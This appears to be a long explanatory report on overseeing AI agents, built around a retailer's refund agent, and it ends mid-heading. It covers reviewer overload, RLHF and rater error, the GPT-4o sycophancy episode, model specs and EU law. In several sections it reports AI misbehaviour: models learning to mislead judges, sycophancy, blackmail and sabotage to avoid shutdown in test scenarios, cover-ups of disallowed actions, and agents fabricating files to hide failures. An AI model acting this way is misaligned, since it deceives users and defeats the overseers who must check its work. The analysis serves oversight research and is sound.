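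Paying for results works no better here. A bonus of 1 for each success, taken from the employer's share, lowers the threshold only to 0.16. Workers below it still delegate without checking, and the employer pays them 0.65 more on average. The bonus would have to exceed 11 of the employer's 14 to persuade a worker who cannot check at all to do the task by hand.

Reducing the cost of the check has a larger effect. By the same arithmetic, halving it lowers the threshold to 0.09. The retailer could do this by showing the warehouse record beside each claim, so that the reviewer doesn't have to look it up. Huang and colleagues also find that improving a worker's checking ability usually raises the employer's payoff more cheaply than improving efficiency, when a unit of either improvement costs the same.

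Buying a better AI system can leave an employer worse off. If the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is poor at checking, with an efficiency of 0.8, stops doing the task by hand and delegates it to the AI without checking the output. The employer's payoff from that worker then falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the thresholds visible, and a real workplace could have quite different ones. They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 cases, and the AI alone matched them on 14. With the AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The model predicts this loss of accuracy in exchange for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

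### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, active developers were proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

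The company's total volume roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly.

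He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which does not show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. A revert happens when someone notices a fault after release, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The count therefore excludes faults that nobody has noticed and those that developers patch in place, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. The share of changes reverted also fell even though reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times, because changes grew about 1.8 times.

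More fundamentally, measuring how well reviewers detect errors requires knowing how many faulty changes reached them and how many they stopped, which revert counts don't show. A steady revert rate could mean that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, that the new code had fewer faults, or that human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. He and his colleagues did look for bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found no excess, which is mildly reassuring, but they could match fixes only by author and code repository, not by file.

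*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that AI-written changes in public projects from 224 organisations were less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very active AI users accounted for it. The decline in review may therefore not be universal.

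### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop that answer from anchoring their own. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study judged first, but still gave up their answer in about a third of the cases where they were right and the assistant was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so we don't know how much judging first helped. It is therefore a sensible precaution with modest support. It suits short verdicts such as whether to pay a refund, but a reviewer who had to write a program before reading the agent's version would save no time. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence suggesting that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

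Seeded errors are known mistakes placed among real cases. The evidence that they measure how well reviewers catch errors is stronger than the evidence that they help reviewers catch more. *EduPanel* shows, for example, that large errors are nearly twice as easy to catch as small ones, so a retailer that seeded only obvious errors would overestimate its reviewers' ability. Seeding might also keep people alert by making errors less rare. If the retailer added 12 false settlements to its monthly sample of 300, reviewers would meet about 18 errors instead of six, but it is unproven that this would help them catch more of the real ones. Organisations can also use seeded errors to test reviewers before launch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that seeding errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use the results to rate staff.

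The case for rotation and breaks rests mainly on research into vigilance and on practice in fields such as aviation. Both should help with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why the doctors studied by Biro and colleagues missed errors in a set of only 18 messages. Rotation also lets people keep doing the task themselves, which may matter more. Under the retailer's $200 limit, staff already settle the 100 large claims without the agent, and the same people should review the small claims it handles.

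Giving reviewers less to check has the most consistent evidence behind it, though none comes from an experiment that varied the volume at random. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company wrote no more comments as their load doubled. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the number and size of AI-assisted changes led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI to help them review reported no less difficulty keeping up. Reviewers also need a record to check the AI's work against. For the retailer, this means giving each reviewer fewer claims, with the warehouse record for each already on the screen.

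## Changing the system's behaviour through feedback

A reviewer who stops a wrong refund corrects only that claim. The agent will probably make the same mistake again unless somebody also changes how it behaves.

Suppose the agent counts the 30-day return period from the order date, while the retailer's policy counts from delivery. A staff member can point this out in a conversation with the agent. The retailer can add a line to the agent's standing instructions or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of correctly settled claims. It can also report the mistake to the laboratory, which may use the report the next time it trains the model.

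| Channel | Who can use it | How soon it acts | What it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in conversation | Anyone talking to the system | At once | The rest of that conversation | Start a new conversation |
| Standing instructions and memory | A deployer for all its users, or a user for one account | From the next request | Every conversation that loads them | Delete the line |
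| Fine-tuning on examples | A deployer with an open-weight model, or whose vendor offers fine-tuning | After preparing examples, training and testing, often days or weeks | Every use of the retrained copy | Go back to the earlier copy |
| A laboratory's training | The laboratory | Usually weeks or months | Everyone who uses the new version | The laboratory restores the earlier version |

The refund agent starts each claim afresh, so a correction made in one conversation would not carry over to the next customer. A standing instruction is the sensible first choice because staff can write, try and delete it in an afternoon.

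Memory works like a standing instruction that the system creates from things people said earlier. The user may not notice when the system relies on a memory. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's published guidance for its models, in which someone is comparing job offers. The model may apply a preference for predictable hours that the person once mentioned, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

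Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the effects of each example are spread across its parameters. A retailer that regrets one group of examples cannot remove them individually, so it has to restore the earlier copy or train again. Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, and it may affect the deployer's legal duties.

Software can count days from delivery exactly, so the retailer should put that rule into its payment system and use feedback for matters that need judgment.

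### A term of tutors' comments

The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed gave the AI learning assistant standing instructions indirectly, through the researchers. In week nine, the researchers condensed the tutors' recurring comments on the assistant into a new system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. In the new prompt, they mainly told the assistant to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints.

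The researchers also improved the tutors' interface that week, letting them filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher, and one rated it the same. There were too many changes at once, and too few tutors, to tell which change helped. The tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. The study looked at the tutors' work, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's answers improved or the students learned more.

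The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. One realised they had seen opposite problems in two chats. Several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but that somebody responsible for the course has to decide what the assistant should do.

At the retailer, reviewers who disagree about refunds for late parcels would give the agent opposite corrections. Whoever turned their comments into an instruction would then be setting refund policy, perhaps without realising it.

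The tutors also suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could apply to all of them, and they expected the repetitive work to be more bearable if they could see the assistant change. A deployer that collects corrections can at least tell reviewers which ones it used.

### How training on preferences works

Laboratories also have to turn many people's judgments into one system's behaviour. They start with a model trained to predict text and train it further on good sample answers. They then use preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

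First, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Second, a separate model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

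*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the reward model's predicted probability that the person chose A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the person did choose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, training moves them closer together by a larger step, because the reward model had given that choice a probability of only 27%.

Third, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which makes the method affordable but also makes a flaw in the reward model dangerous. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. They learn from the same human choices, so the raters' mistakes matter just as much.

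### How raters' errors reach the model

Raters' random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time when they pay attention, but click at random on 30% of comparisons. Overall, they will choose the correct answer 78% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.3, but the correct answer still scores higher.

Rater mistakes that lean in one direction are much worse than random ones. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score. Collecting more comparisons only reinforces this preference, and the language model then learns to sound confident.

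In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on feedback for reading questions and programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

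Later work suggests that careful raters would solve only part of this problem. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic and found that some of the original choices were plain mistakes. In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater preferred the answer that went back to board games.

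But Yeh and colleagues' annotators mostly disagreed for other reasons. In 37% of disagreements they differed in how strict they were, in 29% they valued different qualities, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent two groups who want different things. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the reward model learns to give length no weight, which matches neither group's preference.

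The form that raters fill in can also create errors. Yeh and colleagues found comparisons in which both answers were harmful or wrong, but the original raters could not reject both, so their forced choice entered the data as a preference. A deployer that asks staff to compare drafts should include a "both are bad" option.

People can also sincerely like answers that are bad for them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree too readily, endorsed users' actions more often than human judges of the same situations did. Users still preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. In another study they cite, people gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions had drifted away from reality.

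### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made users' approval a more direct part of training in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

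OpenAI trains its models on several weighted signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. It believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 3. With 10% of the weight on user ratings and the rest on the main signal, the frank answer scores higher overall, 1.9 to 1.65. Raising the weight on user ratings to 30% puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.95 to 1.7.

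Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

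The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts differ somewhat on the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published first, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account attributes it to several changes and says that user ratings probably amplified it. Neither reports retraining the model without the new signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

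#### When ratings and experts disagree

The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn good ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved, and a larger trial with the same ratings would have added very little. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's principles and their own experience, so their unease, though vague, was new information.

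This case is not enough to conclude that expert testers should always have the final say. OpenAI doesn't say how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and people know about this update because it went badly. A better response to such a doubt is to delay the release and build a test for it. OpenAI could have compared the old and new models' replies in a few dozen conversations where someone proposes a bad idea, which would probably have let it measure what seemed "slightly off".

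OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and will let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The retailer should be equally wary of its customers' ratings, because someone who receives a refund they weren't owed is likely to rate the agent highly.

### Written principles

The principles that discouraged sycophancy are in OpenAI's Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as its formal framework for how its models behave. A document like this gives raters and automated judges a common standard, which the tutors lacked. OpenAI checks answers against the Spec during training and uses it to evaluate new versions of its models.

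OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company reasons that instructions can't anticipate every situation, so models need to understand what people intend and value.

Faithfulness to human intent comes first, but it doesn't mean literal obedience. According to Infobae, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users guide the work within both. The revised Spec adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and clearer guidance on side effects and when an action needs authorisation. It also drops most detailed style rules, because OpenAI now infers each user's preferences from their comments and context.

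The Spec keeps a firmer rule on objectivity, even though that last change might seem to invite more flattery. A user can ask the model to take a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely to please the user.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, which he considers solid. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness because the document is meant to guide judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

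OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles. The GPT-4o update showed that publishing a principle isn't enough to make a model follow it.

### How far training carries over

Training on principles is worthwhile only if models apply them in situations that the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, whose own written principles for Claude are called its constitution. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. (A token is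 a word or part of a word.)

| Examples used for extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its ethics and values | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

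Training on advice worked best for the amount of data used, even though the advice examples least resembled the test. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

Training on scenarios close to the test, by contrast, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This can leave a laboratory worse informed than before, because the test no longer reveals a problem the model still has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training.

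The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the examples of resisting temptation with the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF, but this worked even less well than the selection that gave 15%. They think the preference model was poor at identifying the right behaviour in such situations, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem of inherited errors.

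Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

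Lindsey's assessment probably describes the usual result better. Kutasov and colleagues chose a known failure, tried many sets of examples and reported which ones worked, mostly on small and mid-sized models. Their first attempt, with 10,000 examples, barely carried over. They warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations and can't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. The two accounts suggest that training can carry over widely, but that a laboratory can't assume it has without testing the model on something quite different from the training examples.

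The retailer should test its own corrections in the same way. After telling the agent to count from delivery, staff could try claims involving two deliveries or a gift sent to someone else, plus some ordinary claims to check that nothing else has changed. They should keep these test cases out of the agent's instructions and training examples. It may also help to include the reason for the rule in the instructions, which is that customers can't try on a coat before it arrives. This adds only one sentence, although Kutasov and colleagues tested reasons in training data, not in instructions.

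### When careless approvals become training data

After a few months, the retailer will have thousands of staff-approved claims and may want to fine-tune the agent on them. Those records don't show which approvals followed a careful check. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Training an agent on their decisions would have meant presenting those commands as examples to follow.

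Suppose half of the month's 198 wrong small refunds are obvious and half are subtle, and hurried reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They approve about 10 obvious errors and 89 subtle ones. If the retailer trains the agent on the approved claims and the agent repeats only the errors they contain, it will make 99 errors the next month, of which the reviewers will catch about 18. Reported errors will fall from 99 to 18, a drop of more than 80%, while real errors will fall by only half. The reviewers' detection rate will drop from 50% to 18%, even though they are working exactly as before.

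This example assumes that the agent learns nothing about the reviewers, but Mitchell and colleagues fear that it would. They argue that if training rewards approval, an agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. The reviewers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less informative. An agent that could predict what reviewers won't inspect could also leave its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach.

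They present this loop as an argument and don't measure it in a working deployment. There is better evidence for its parts. Reviewers do approve things they haven't read, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on human judgments can teach a model to persuade its judges. The GPT-4o update is probably the closest real case, though the feedback came from users' ratings rather than staff approvals.

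Mitchell and colleagues would allow preference training to play a part in oversight, provided that someone audits the approvals against an independent measure. The retailer can use the warehouse log for this. It should train the agent only on claims that staff or a program have checked against the log. It should then judge the retrained agent by checking a fresh random sample of its claims against the log, because a higher approval rate could mean only that the agent's mistakes have become harder to see.

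## What the law requires before deployment

The retailer can design most of its limits, checks and corrections as it likes. The detailed oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and a refund agent usually isn't one. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify a customer-service agent that pays refunds as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An invoice agent like the manufacturer's is high-risk only if it assesses someone's creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk.

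An employer's AI system for screening job applicants stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter signs every rejection. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area where it is used.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which were due to start on 2 August 2026.

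| Start date | Systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, education, law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts |

Legislators postponed these EU AI Act requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

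A system already on the EU market before its start date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore use an applicant screener from 2026 for years without coming under the new duties, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. This gives vendors a reason not to redesign an old system, even one that needs correcting.

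### The duties under each form

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Build in ways to override the system and stop it safely | Appoint overseers with authority, and suspend use if the system presents a risk |
| Verification | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
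| Feedback | Limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider's main duty is to ensure that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

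With one exception, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use these abilities on a particular output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also doesn't set a rate at which overseers must detect errors, so a provider could supply everything it lists and the overseers could still miss most errors. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks especially weak, since knowing about incidents didn't seem to make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful.

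The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can otherwise organise the work as it chooses, within the provider's instructions. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. The deployer must keep logs, which will help it reconstruct what happened but do not replace an outside reference.

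Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that these provisions suit agents badly, because people deploy agents so that they can run with little human involvement. A stop button, for example, would not have saved PocketOS's database. The criticism is fair to the list of abilities, which all assume an attentive person, but less fair to Article 14 as a whole, because oversight measures must also match the system's autonomy and the provider can build them in. For a fast agent, that could reasonably mean tight permissions.

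### When a change brings new duties

Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a system that screens job applicants might learn from the careers of the people its users hire. It would have no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done, so further training could reinforce an early bias against some group.

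Other corrections can require a new assessment of the whole system. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A deployer that modifies a high-risk system in this way becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

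The technical size of a change therefore doesn't determine its legal effect. Retraining that the provider planned and documented may bring no new duties. But the retailer could become a provider by adding one line to the standing instructions that tells its customer-service agent to decide who may buy on credit.

The boundary is harder to find for agents because they adapt as they work, through memory and the results of their own actions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until these are published,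 a deployer that plans to fine-tune a high-risk system should ask the provider whether its assessment covers the change.

### When a human check counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and applies regardless of the Act's risk classes. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome themselves.

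The standard example of an automated decision covered by the law is software that refuses a loan by itself. Refusing a $50 refund probably doesn't affect most customers seriously enough to be covered, although a customer could argue that denying money owed under a contract has a legal effect.

A human check takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the person has real influence on it. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. A loan officer would meet that standard if they read the application, asked about a gap in the applicant's income and could approve the loan against the software's advice, but not if they signed two hundred refusals an hour.

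The human check also has to come at the right point. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The score can still be the decision when a clerk at the lender passes it along.

The law firm DLA Piper sees the AI Act and data protection law converging in what they expect of oversight in practice. That seems right about what the loan officer must be able to do, but the officer's review has different legal effects under the two laws. A genuine review can take the loan decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, while the scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act.

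#### What makes oversight real

In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which means actually trying to reduce the risks to the people affected. The paper is not a legal interpretation, but an organisation that met all four conditions would have a much stronger case that its reviewers make real decisions.

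Employers can easily undermine the last condition. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff could have overridden the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

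Agreement rates, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, can't show whether a review was genuine. An audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the process is automated and to add oversight accordingly. This is sensible for the lender too, because its compliance would then not depend on how carefully its busy officers read.

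### Singapore's finance rules and American medical devices

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, leaves more of the choice to the institution. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines under which banks and insurers would list their AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls. Breaching MAS guidelines carries no penalty in itself, but it can count against a firm when MAS assesses the firm's risk.

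MAS has a separate framework for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes it as guidance on how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them for human review. Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one type of banking customer-service agent. Technology vendors have an interest in less oversight, but if the cost is anywhere near that high, a bank would want to concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest actions.

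Counting reliance has an advantage over the EU's approach. If a bank stops double-checking a system and starts to depend on it, the system's rating should rise. Its EU class would stay the same because it is based on the system's purpose. The drawback of counting reliance is that the bank rates its own systems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates feedback directly. The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance, when it reviews the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

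Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and expects to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Its plan would specify the images it will collect, how it will retrain the model and the scores a new version must reach. A version that reaches those scores can go to hospitals without another submission to the FDA. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would have to go back to the agency.

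The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Both arrangements let makers correct a system without waiting for a regulator each time, but their reliability depends on the tests in the plan. For example, a plan built on OpenAI's standard tests would have allowed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

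### Does naming an overseer shift the blame?

An organisation that appoints a human overseer can blame that person when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. On this view, a legal duty to appoint overseers can make matters worse, because a company can put a poor system into use and hold the overseer responsible for harm they could not have prevented.

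In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. She could have been watching the road, so the objection only partly fits this case. The objection applies fully to a refund reviewer who cannot see the warehouse log, or to the finance manager with three hundred drafts to sign in an hour.

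The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers but none on the individual overseer. An overseer's lack of training, authority or support is evidence that the deployer breached Article 26. But having no duties under the Act protects the overseer only from the Act's own penalties. An employer can still dismiss the person whose name is on the approval, and prosecutors can act under other laws, as they did in Tempe.

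In its reply, the EDPS says that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle and why the procedures didn't help. It also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations justify their use of automated decisions, publish how well their oversight performs in tests and disclose whether that oversight is genuine or symbolic.

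Publishing test results would probably protect overseers most, because the evidence would exist before anything went wrong. If the retailer launches the agent after measuring that its reviewers catch 70% of errors under the conditions it has given them, it has accepted that they will miss the other 30%, and can't fairly treat each miss as a reviewer's personal failure. The objection is therefore a strong argument against appointing overseers without testing them, but a weaker one against having overseers at all, because without them nobody could stop a harmful decision.

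### The Air Canada ruling

Air Canada tried to place responsibility for a wrong answer on the chatbot that gave it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy page, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

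Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had provided. In February 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

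The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company might have a stronger defence where a customer had clear reason to doubt the answer. The airline had noted the error before the hearing so it could update the chatbot. That feedback could help later customers, but it didn't settle what the airline owed Moffatt.

The retailer has the same exposure, because its $200 limit stops the agent from paying a large claim but not from promising a customer $1,950 by email. Customer emails therefore need their own control, such as fixed wording for any message that commits the retailer to pay.

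## Choosing the form of authority for each action

The law requires human involvement in some decisions, but a retailer can mostly choose how to supervise refunds. Control, verification and feedback stop different errors, and their costs grow at different rates as an agent takes on more work.

| | Control | Verification | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before or during the action | After the output, before anyone relies on it | On later cases, once someone has found an error |
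| Errors it can stop | Actions outside a limit, and harmful steps that an approver recognises | Errors that the standard or an outside reference exposes | Repeats of an error whose cause is known |
| How its cost grows with volume | Limits: hardly at all. Approvals: with every action | With every output checked, though a random sample can stay the same size | With the number of different causes, whatever the number of cases |
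| How its failure shows | As damage already done, often beside a normal-looking approval log | Late, through complaints or an audit | The old error returns, or new ones appear in cases nobody tested |

Suppose the refund agent grows from 10,000 claims a month to 100,000. Approving each claim would take ten times as much staff time. A random sample of 300 with no errors would support the same limit on the error rate as before, and correcting an instruction would take no more work. But reviewers would find about the same handful of errors in a sample of 300 whether the month's claims contained 200 errors or 2,000, so the forms that take less staff time would leave more individual mistakes uncorrected.

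### What the organisation can observe

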